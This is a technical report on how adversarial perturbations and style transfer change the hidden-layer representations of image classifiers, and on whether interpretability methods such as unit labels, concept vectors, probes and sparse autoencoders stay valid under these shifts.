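# How adversarial perturbations and image stylisation change hidden representations, and whether explanations still hold

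## What do interpretation methods read, and what would it mean for an explanation to stay valid?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire truck". Hidden layers sit between the pixels and the scores, and each one turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Training sets the weights of these layers, so researchers have to find out afterwards what an activation stands for. They do this with interpretability methods, which produce explanations in several forms: a word attached to a single neuron, a direction in activation space that stands for "striped", or a heat map laid over the picture.

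Researchers mostly compute such explanations on ordinary photographs, which this report calls "clean images". Adversarial perturbations and stylisation alter photographs in ways that may make these explanations invalid. An adversarial perturbation changes the pixels too little for a person to notice but can still change the predicted class. Stylisation, or style transfer, replaces the picture's textures and colours but leaves the object recognisable by its shape. Both produce a distribution shift, which means that the images a tool is used on differ from the images it was fitted on.

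### What the methods read

Cut the network $f$ at some layer $L$. The first part, $f_{\to L}$, carries an image $x$ to the activations of that layer, and the second part, $f_{L\to}$, carries those activations to the class scores:

$$f(x) = f_{L\to}(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = f_{\to L}(x).$$

The vector $h(x)$ is the representation of $x$ at layer $L$. In a convolutional layer, the activations form a width × height × channels block, with one channel per filter. Flattening this block gives $h(x)$. A "unit" is a single neuron or a single channel.

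Many different images share the same representation. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) calls the properties that differ between such images the layer's invariances. Later layers receive only $h(x)$, so they cannot react to anything about the image that $h(x)$ does not retain. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses information theory to make a similar point, that no layer can hold more information about the image than the layer before it. Deeper layers instead arrange the information so that a flat boundary separates the classes more easily.

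Unit labels are the simplest thing to read from a layer. In Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, the raw material is Broden, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit $k$ the method finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then compares the regions above the threshold, $M_k$, with the annotated regions $L_c$ for each concept $c$:

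$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The unit gets the label of the best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, so even on clean images the label describes a tendency that can have many exceptions.

A concept vector is a direction in activation space. To find the one for "striped", Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect the activations of striped images and of random images, train a linear classifier to tell them apart, and take the vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary. If $g_k$ gives the score of class $k$ as a function of the activations $h(x)$, the class's sensitivity to the concept is the slope of the score along $v$, $\nabla g_k(h(x)) \cdot v$. The share of the class's images with a positive slope summarises this sensitivity across the class.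 Because any two sets of images yield a vector, even a meaningless one, Kim and colleagues refit it, typically 500 times against different random images, and keep the concept only if the share differs reliably from one half. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, find concept vectors without labelled examples by factorising a layer's activations into a few recurring components. A person then has to interpret each component by looking at the images that show it most strongly.

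Linear probes use the same mathematics, but only to test whether a property can be read from a layer. A probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W h(x) + b)$ and learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples while the network stays frozen. High accuracy means the property is readable from the layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that high accuracy does not mean the network uses the property, since activations can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

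Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) respond to a difficulty with single units. A layer may encode more features than it has dimensions, a situation known as superposition, and then the features' directions overlap and one unit reacts to several unrelated things. An SAE has an encoder that rewrites $h(x)$ as a long vector $z(x)$ with few non-zero entries, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, write the second step as

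$$\hat h(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature and the columns together make up the dictionary.

Reconstruction methods turn a representation back into an image. One approach uses gradient descent to search for an image that produces the same activations, with a penalty that keeps the image smooth. Another trains a network to invert the representation. Rombach and colleagues sample several images for one representation. The layer has kept whatever stays the same across these images and discarded whatever varies. They restrict the samples to images that are likely under the training data, which they say excludes adversarial images.

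A basic saliency map is the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. The derivative is taken through the whole network, without splitting it at layer $L$.

These tools differ in how much of them is already settled before a changed image arrives.

| Tool | Settled in advance | Computed for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Unit label | threshold and word, from clean images | activation map |
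| Concept vector | direction, from clean images | slope of the class score along it |
| Linear probe | weights, from clean images | predicted property |
| SAE | encoder and dictionary, from clean images | active features, rebuilt activations |
| Reconstruction, trained | inverting network, from clean images | picture |
| Reconstruction, by search | smoothness penalty, chosen by hand | picture |
| Gradient saliency map | nothing | pixel scores |

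Anything in the middle column can go out of date. For example, if a perturbation raises a unit's activations everywhere in the image, the old threshold marks far more than 0.5% of the positions. The overlap score then falls sharply, even if the unit still responds most strongly to the same objects. A gradient saliency map has no fitted part that can go out of date, so when one misleads, the cause is the gradient or how people read it.

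### The two changes to the image

An attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss $J$, the training penalty for wrong answers, subject to a size limit $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as the worst case within a radius $\epsilon$ of the image. The attacks below usually use $p = \infty$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

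The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from a first-order approximation. Let $g = \nabla_x J(f(x), y)$ be the gradient of the loss at the true class $y$. For small $\delta$ the loss rises by about $g \cdot \delta$, and this sum is largest when every pixel moves the full distance $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big).$$

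Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps of a smaller size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\mathrm{proj}_\epsilon$ moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$ back to the limit. FGSM uses one gradient for the whole distance, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and so can adjust to curvature in the loss.

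Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired class $y'$ and the plus with a minus, so that the loss for $y'$ falls. (Mikriukov and colleagues print the targeted update with a plus, but it should be a minus when $J$ is cross-entropy.) Targeted attacks are more useful for studying representations because the experimenter knows in advance which class's features should appear. An attacker can also use the same method to change the explanation, by optimising the pixels while holding the prediction fixed.

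Style transfer combines two pictures into a third, with the layout and outlines of the first and the textures and colours of the second. The change is large and visible, is not bounded by $\epsilon$, and is not optimised against the classifier under study. A cue-conflict image, such as a car covered in pineapple skin, has the shape of one class and the texture of another. It has no single correct label until the experimenter decides whether shape or texture determines the label.

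### Three checks

"Valid" can mean at least three things for an explanation, and a tool can pass on one and fail on another.

The first is meaning, or whether the component still responds to what its label names. Testing this requires annotations for the changed image. An adversarial perturbation doesn't visibly move anything, so the masks drawn on the clean image still apply. Under stylisation, the masks for objects and parts mostly still apply, but those for texture, material and colour do not. For example, if stylisation replaces a zebra's stripes with watercolour blotches, a stripe detector that stops responding is still consistent with its label.

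Fidelity is the question for tools that rebuild activations: are the rebuilt activations still close to the real ones? Barez and colleagues give two measures. Unexplained variance divides the squared error of the reconstruction by the ordinary spread of the activations around their mean $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - \hat h(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x) - \bar h\|^2}.$$

Loss recovery measures how much performance survives when the rebuilt activations are put back into the network, on a scale where 0 corresponds to wiping the layer out and 1 to leaving it untouched. This second measure matters because a small error in a direction the later layers are sensitive to can do more harm than a large error elsewhere. The first measure can also mislead when comparing clean and changed images. If the change spreads the activations out, the denominator grows along with the error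 and the ratio can look steady, so it is safer to use the clean denominator for both.

Lim and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect fidelity to fall under distribution shift. Most of the energy in activations lies in a limited number of directions, and an SAE learns its dictionary around the directions that dominate in its training data. A shift in the inputs can rotate the dominant directions away from the ones the dictionary covers best. They prove that projecting the shifted activations onto the old directions then produces more error than projecting them onto the best set of the same size, and that the extra error grows with the square of the misalignment. Even the best set leaves some error, which no repair of the dictionary can remove. Their experiments are on language models, but the argument does not depend on anything specific to text.

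The last check is effect: does altering the component still change the output as the explanation claims? The slope along a concept vector is one version, valid for very small steps. A blunter version deletes the direction $v$ from the representation,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v,$$

and measures the drop in performance. Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a component as the fraction of performance lost when one replaces its activations with reference values. A large loss is good evidence that the component matters. A small one is ambiguous, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

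The evidence is against using reconstruction fidelity as a substitute for causal effect, although fidelity is much easier to measure. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports on fifteen sparse dictionaries for one scientific model. Thirteen steered the model less well than a baseline that requires only one subtraction, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would work well. A stable set of active features is also not enough to show that an explanation still holds. Lim and colleagues point out that a feature can keep exactly the same activation values while its meaning and causal effect change, because both depend on the decoder's directions.

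### When a changed explanation is correct

If a perturbation changes a network's prediction from "fire truck" to "banana", a change in the explanation may be correct, because the network now computes something else. An explanation that stayed the same would be suspect. The checks on meaning and effect can also give different results here. If a unit labelled "banana" becomes active on the attacked truck, it fails on meaning because there is no banana in the picture, but it may pass on effect if its activity raises the score for "banana".

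An early measure of stability, due to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. It assumes that the explanation should stay the same when the prediction does. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a model may compute the same label in different ways. In their toy example, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units gives a point and its slightly perturbed neighbours the same class, yet some of the neighbours have representations far from the original's and close to those of the other class. If the explanation changes for these neighbours, it reflects a real difference in how the network represents them.

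They therefore propose to divide by the change in the representation instead. With $e_x$ for the explanation of $x$, and all divisions inside the norms taken entry by entry, the measure is

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\| (e_x - e_{x'}) / e_x \big\|_p}{\max\big( \big\| (h(x) - h(x')) / h(x) \big\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min} \big)},$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the representation does not move at all. A high value means that the explanation moved a great deal while the representation hardly moved, and that is the case to worry about. The principle is sound, though the formula is awkward for image networks. Many of their units output exactly zero on a given image, and the relative change of a zero is undefined. There is also a gap between "the representation moved" and "the computation changed", since a layer can move a long way in directions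 that the later layers ignore. Only the check on effect closes that gap.

### Two baselines for every shift

A statement such as "the attack moved the representation by 40%" means little without comparisons, including one with random noise of equal size. By the first-order argument behind FGSM, the attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon \|g\|_1$, which is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Noise that moves each pixel by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random changes the loss by zero on average, with a typical size of $\epsilon \|g\|_2$. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the first number can be up to 388 times the second. Consistent with this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks need very strong noise before their answers change. If an explanation breaks under an attack but holds under the noise, the attack's direction is the cause.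 If it breaks under both, the explanation tool is fragile even to random changes, and the failure is not specific to adversarial attacks.

The noise has to match the perturbation in overall length as well as in its limit per pixel. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ has the same limit per pixel as an FGSM perturbation but only about 58% of its overall length. This baseline is cruder for stylised images, because noise as large as the change made by stylisation may hide the object completely.

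The other comparison is with the ordinary variation between clean images. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two photographs drawn at random, then

$$\frac{\|h(x') - h(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|^2}$$

expresses the shift from $x$ to its altered version $x'$ in natural units. A value of 1 means that the alteration moved the representation as far as swapping in an unrelated photograph typically would. Drawing both photographs from the same class gives a stricter yardstick, since a shift can be small next to the distance between a truck and a banana and still exceed anything that separates one truck from another. Cosine similarity, which many studies report instead, needs the same treatment. After a ReLU, the common operation that sets negative activations to zero, no two representations can have a cosine below zero, and unrelated photographs may score well above it. A cosine of 0.6 between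 a clean image and its attacked copy could be a modest disturbance in one layer and a complete loss of resemblance in another.

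## How does an invisible change in the pixels become a large change in the deep layers?

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours gives a network 150,528 input numbers. Changing each by one grey level in 255 is invisible, but all 150,528 changes can push a unit's output in the same direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based the simplest account of adversarial perturbations on this effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They showed that even a single linear unit is vulnerable to such perturbations, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

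### Many small changes add up

A linear unit with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot x$. Suppose the attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Then

$$w \cdot \big(x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big) = w \cdot x + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

No term in the sum cancels another, so with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the change to any one pixel stays at $\epsilon$.

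With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 1/255$, the activation moves by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 / 255 \approx 5.9$ if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}/255 \approx 0.015$. The first shift is 388 times the second, the same factor that separated an attack from noise in the earlier comparison of losses.

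Whether 5.9 is a lot depends on how large $w \cdot x$ was to begin with. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) writes out the perturbation that exactly reverses a linear unit's output,

$$x' = x - \frac{2\,|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot x)\,\mathrm{sign}(w),$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that sum is about 1,505, so reversing an activation of 2 takes a change of 0.0027 per pixel, which is less than one grey level. An activation of about 2 is what one would expect if pixel values were around 0.5 and the signs of the weights had nothing to do with the picture. Trained weights do match patterns in pictures, so a real unit can have a larger activation and take more effort to reverse.

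Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Moving every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a big change for a photograph, though people can still read the digits. After one FGSM step, a convolutional network misclassified 87% of small colour photographs, with an average confidence of 96.6% in its wrong answers.

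Another of their experiments shows how much the direction of the perturbation matters. A network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. The error rate was still 86.2% after training with random noise of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ on every pixel, but it fell to 17.9% when a larger version was trained on FGSM images. Random noise almost never contains the coordinated pattern, so training on it gives the network almost no examples of the attack.

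A ReLU network, however, is linear only within regions of the input space, and its slopes change at the borders, where a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds exactly where a line through an image crosses these borders. Even small FGSM steps cross borders, and they cross more than steps in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account.

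It does refute the strict version, in which the clean image and its attacked copy lie in the same linear region. But a path can cross many borders and still climb steadily if the slope changes only a little at each one. The success of a one-step attack suggests that this often happens. Because of the crossings, though, the gradient at the clean image can't be treated as an exact guide to the whole path.

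### The change grows with depth

A unit in the first layer of a convolutional network receives only a small part of the image's 150,528 input values. In a ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, it receives a window of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. A coordinated perturbation changes such a unit's output only about 12 times as much as a perturbation with random signs would. Deeper units draw on larger parts of the image and receive changes that earlier layers have already enlarged.

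Small increases at each layer can compound into a large change. Suppose each layer increased the size of the change, relative to the activations, by a hypothetical 20%. After twenty layers it would have grown 38-fold, so a change that started at 2% of the signal would end at about three quarters of it. Random noise grows less because most of it lies in directions that the layers don't enlarge. The attacker's gradient is computed back through all the layers, so it identifies the pixel changes that successive layers amplify.

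Mikriukov and colleagues measured this growth in VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3-Large, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They chose 50 images from each of eight classes: taxi, fire truck, garbage truck, pickup truck, horse, zebra, orange and banana. They then used three gradient methods to attack each image towards each of the seven other classes in all five networks, which gave 42,000 attacked images.

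Two of these methods, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), are almost the same procedure, so their nearly identical results do not count as independent confirmation. The third, the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), looks for the smallest perturbation that still produces the target class. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + \beta\, q(x + \delta),$$

where $q$ is a penalty for missing the target and $\beta$ sets its weight. Mikriukov and colleagues also pasted ready-made patches, designed to produce the answer "banana", onto the 400 clean images. A patch is visible but covers only a small area.

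In every network and for every attack, the cosine similarity between the activations of a clean image and those of its attacked copy fell with depth across four layers spread through the network. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, it came close to 0.2 under BIM and PGD. That corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, at which two vectors of equal length are about 1.26 times that length apart.

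They call the pattern a "snowball effect" and describe the decline as exponential, but four layers per network are too few to tell an exponential curve from other accelerating ones. More seriously, they don't report the cosine similarity for random noise of the same size or for pairs of unrelated clean photographs. The measurements therefore show that the deep layers change more than the early ones, but not whether an attacked photograph of a truck ends up as far from its original as a photograph of a banana would be.

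C&W also changes the predicted class, but the similarity falls much less than it does under BIM and PGD. Those two attacks keep altering the image after the prediction has changed, until the model is almost completely confident in the target class. Much of the damage they do to the representation is therefore not needed to change the prediction. The patches disturbed the early layers about as much as BIM and PGD did, but by the last layer the similarity was close to the C&W level.

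### How many directions carry the change?

Write the change in the representation as

$$\Delta h = h(x + \delta) - h(x).$$

If $\Delta h$ always pointed in a few directions, inspecting them could show what the attack does. Mikriukov and colleagues tested for this in one late layer of each network with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the data's variance each explains. They treated each position in the activation map as a separate vector with one entry per channel.

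Depending on the network and the attack, 0.3% to 11.5% of the components held half the variance. They conclude that the change is built from a few meaningful directions. To hold 90% of the variance, though, it took between 7.6% and 58.3% of the components. The low ends of both ranges come from the patches, which add much the same pattern to every image. For BIM, the percentages translate into these numbers of directions:

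| Network | Channels | Directions for half the variance | Directions for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 44 | 272 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 46 | 272 |
| MobileNet | 960 | 36 | 342 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 59 | 298 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 53 | 487 |

Inspecting 298 directions would not give anyone a simple account of the attack. The change is concentrated compared with one spread evenly over all channels, which would need half of the components for half of the variance. But ordinary activations are concentrated too, as Lim and colleagues' analysis assumed, and the difference between two clean photographs presumably would be as well. Without a figure for clean photographs, one can't say whether attacks use unusually few directions.

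Variance also doesn't measure the effect on the output, so Mikriukov and colleagues made an intervention. They set every negative entry of $\Delta h$ to zero and applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes the data as sums of a few components that contain no negative numbers. They extracted three components per attack. Starting from the clean representation, they then moved along one component $m$ at a time,

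$$h(x) + \gamma\,(\Delta h \cdot m)\,m, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

with $m$ scaled to length 1, and recorded the network's confidence in the original class and in the target. At $\gamma = 1$ the step is exactly as long as the attack's own movement along $m$, so the test does not exaggerate it.

One or two of the three components were usually enough to reproduce the attack, raising the target's confidence and lowering the original's, though more slowly than the full change did. The remaining component usually strengthened the original class. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that this happens because the analysis discards the negative entries, which record the channels the attack weakened. Changing the prediction from "pickup truck" to "banana" obviously involves weakening the evidence for "pickup truck", and the analysis leaves that part out.

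The network's structure makes the result less surprising. In ResNet50 they worked on the output of the last block, after which the network only averages over positions, applies one linear layer and converts the scores to probabilities. Moving this output along $m$ therefore changes each class's score in proportion to the overlap between $m$ and that class's weights, so any direction that overlaps well with the "banana" weights will raise the "banana" score. They don't report the effect of an equally long step along a direction taken from clean photographs of bananas, which would have been a useful comparison.

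The experiments support the "few directions" idea for the effect on the output but contradict it for the change as a whole. One or two directions can produce the wrong answer, while the rest of the change spreads over hundreds of others. As a result, even when an explanation tool measures a direction unrelated to either class, the value may still be disturbed.

Mikriukov and colleagues also asked whether the directions depend on the class the attack starts from. For ResNet50 attacks aimed at "taxi", they took all three components from each of the 21 combinations of attack and source class (three gradient attacks, seven classes), which gave 63 vectors. Grouping these by cosine similarity produced two large clusters of about 20 vectors each and several clusters of about three. These sizes would result if each combination contributed one vector to each large cluster and its third vector were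 specific to the source class. The large clusters include vectors from trucks, animals and fruit, so these directions depend little on the source class.

They describe the directions as specific to the target, but they never compare vectors aimed at different targets, such as "taxi" and "banana". The intervention indirectly supports their claim, since the same direction can't make both "taxi" and "banana" the top answer from the same starting point. One of the two large clusters could still be a general effect of being attacked. The raw similarities can also be high for unrelated vectors, as with activations after a ReLU, because NMF vectors have no negative entries either. Two unrelated vectors with entries spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

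Some attack directions do not depend on the source image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single perturbations that change the predicted class of most natural images they are added to. A perturbation computed from a fairly small set of images still works on new ones, and often on other networks.

### Matching the representation of another image

Attacks on the label change the representation as a by-product. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made the representation itself the target. They take a source image $x_s$, say a car, and a guide image $x_g$, say a dog, and solve

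$$\min_{x'} \|h(x') - h(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty < \delta_{\max}.$$

The altered image has to look like the car but have the hidden activations of the dog, which is the guide image. The search doesn't use class labels. Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, and limited the change in each pixel to 10 grey levels out of 255. At this setting, Sabour and colleagues found hardly any visible distortion and no trace of the guide in the resulting images.

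They tried 100 random pairs at FC7, a late layer with 4,096 units. The network never assigned the altered image to the source's class, and in 95% of cases it assigned it to the guide's class. In FC7, the average distance to the guide fell to 12% of the original distance between source and guide, compared with 66% in the second convolutional layer under the same pixel limit. Deep layers are easier to move toward a guide image, which fits the growth with depth that Mikriukov and colleagues found eight years later.

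Sabour and colleagues also compared the altered images with clean ones. Only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two ordinary images of the source class typically are to each other. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. So here the representation moves as far as it would if the picture were changed, and it ends up close to the guide's.

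They also compared which units were active for the source image and the altered image. The table gives the number of units active for both as a percentage of those active for either.

| Layer | Representation matched to a guide | Attack on the label only |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

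The overlap shrinks with depth for both kinds of attack. The total number of active units changes little in the convolutional layers, so the perturbation switches some units off and others on. An overlap of 12% may be close to chance. If two unrelated images each activated a quarter of the units, the expected overlap would be 14%.

If the altered car image produces almost the same FC7 activations as the dog image, a unit label, concept vector or probe at that layer will give almost the same explanation for both. Choosing concepts more carefully or training a better probe can't help, because most of the information about the car is missing from those activations.

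Sabour and colleagues tested the linear account by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image and repeating the search under the same limits. The best results got no closer to the guide than 80% of the original distance, while the full search reached 12% on average. This is compatible with the success of FGSM, because a linear approximation can be good enough for raising one number, the loss, but useless for the much harder task of bringing 4,096 numbers to chosen values.

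Part of the explanation may be that an image has so many values to adjust. Caffenet takes in 154,587 numbers, nearly 38 for every unit in FC7. Sabour and colleagues found that the network doesn't need to be trained. With random weights made orthogonal to one another, the distance in FC7 also fell to 12%, and with ordinary random weights it fell to 26%. The number of dimensions can't be the full explanation, though, because they got closer to the guide in a layer with 64,896 units than in an earlier one with 43,264. The method often needed visible changes on low-resolution images and handwritten digits, and it struggled at FC7 in a network retrained to recognise photographic styles.

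### Predictive patterns that people do not see

Random networks show that hidden layers can be easy to steer without any training. They don't explain why a perturbation made for one trained network so often fools another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the answer in the data. They call any function from an image to a number a feature. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label,

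$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0,$$

and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the class well on clean images, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small to see. Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust ones.

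Their main experiment uses training images that contain nothing a person would count as evidence for the assigned label. They slightly perturb a photograph of a dog until a trained network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat", although it still looks like a dog. After doing the same for the whole training set, they train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on clean, correctly labelled photographs. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless flaws of one particular network, the new network would have learned nothing useful.

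On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new network reached 63.3% when the target classes were random. Training on the original data gives 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. The perturbation might also add a faint visible trace of the target class, which could explain the result. A stricter version of the experiment rules this out by always giving the same wrong label to the same class. If every visible dog is labelled "cat", a network that relies on what is visible will call clean dogs "cats" and score below chance. The new network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on a restricted version of ImageNet, so the perturbations contain patterns that correlate with the target class in ordinary photographs.

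This could explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data find similar patterns, so a perturbation that manipulates those patterns works on more than one network. Among five architectures, the original perturbations most often fooled those that learned best from the relabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial perturbation works this way. They cite examples, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that fool a network without using predictive patterns and do not transfer.

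The word "feature" may still overstate how widely useful non-robust features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images reduced to their non-robust features, using methods that need no class labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They fitted a linear probe and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, though ordinary classifiers may still use them. Results on classifiers may therefore not carry over to vision encoders trained without labels, and Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred poorly between the two.

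The patterns can also be ones that humans recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that some non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A unit that reacts to whiskers could have a sensible label on clean images and still be easy to trigger with a faint pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't see, an explanation that shows only what people can recognise leaves out part of the computation, even on clean images. In their view, explanations that are both readable and faithful require training the network differently.

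### Features that share dimensions

Predictive patterns in the data do not by themselves explain why a perturbation affects so many features at once in a hidden layer. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose a mechanism inside the representation. Suppose a layer encodes features as directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of length 1, so that $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. To read feature $j$, a later layer projects $h$ onto $v_j$ and gets

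$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, which superposition rules out.

Suppose 100 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.0$ to the target's readout, as much as the target feature itself would add at full strength. This is the linear argument again, with overlaps in place of weights. On ordinary images only a few features are active at once, and two of these 100 at full strength would add only 0.2.

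If the 100 directions in the example are perpendicular to one another, the squares of their overlaps with $v_j$ sum to exactly 1, so $v_j$ is the sum of the 100 directions, each multiplied by 0.1. The hundred small changes therefore produce the same vector as the target feature would, and neither later layers nor a tool that reads the activations can distinguish the two cases.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task in which they could control the overlaps. The input contains several numbers for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. A network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$ for each class. If $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ must overlap. Unlike with photographs, the researchers could recompute the correct class after a perturbation,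 so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct answer.

Their Proposition 1 gives the best perturbation of a fixed length for moving an input from class $s$ to class $t$. The gap between the two scores changes by

$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top} W_e\, \delta,$$

and for a fixed length of $\delta$ this is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as

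$$W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

When directions overlap, this vector has non-zero entries for inputs that belong to classes other than $s$ and $t$, so the attacker gains by changing evidence that should not affect the decision.

The perturbations that PGD found matched the formula closely. Their average cosine similarity with the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$ is the gradient of the gap between the two scores, whether or not any features overlap. PGD follows gradients, so a close match was expected.

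Varying the compression gives better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of the 1,000 attacks attempted at each strength succeeded. When the number of dimensions was fixed, accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes rose. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. These results show that overlap between class directions causes the vulnerability, at least in this setting.

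It can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Two networks may store their features in rotated versions of the same arrangement. A rotation preserves all the overlaps, so both networks have the same best perturbation (Proposition 2). Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through the training data, by changing which classes' inputs tended to be active together. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also trace transfer to shared data, and Stevinson and colleagues add an intermediate step in which correlations in the data determine which features overlap.

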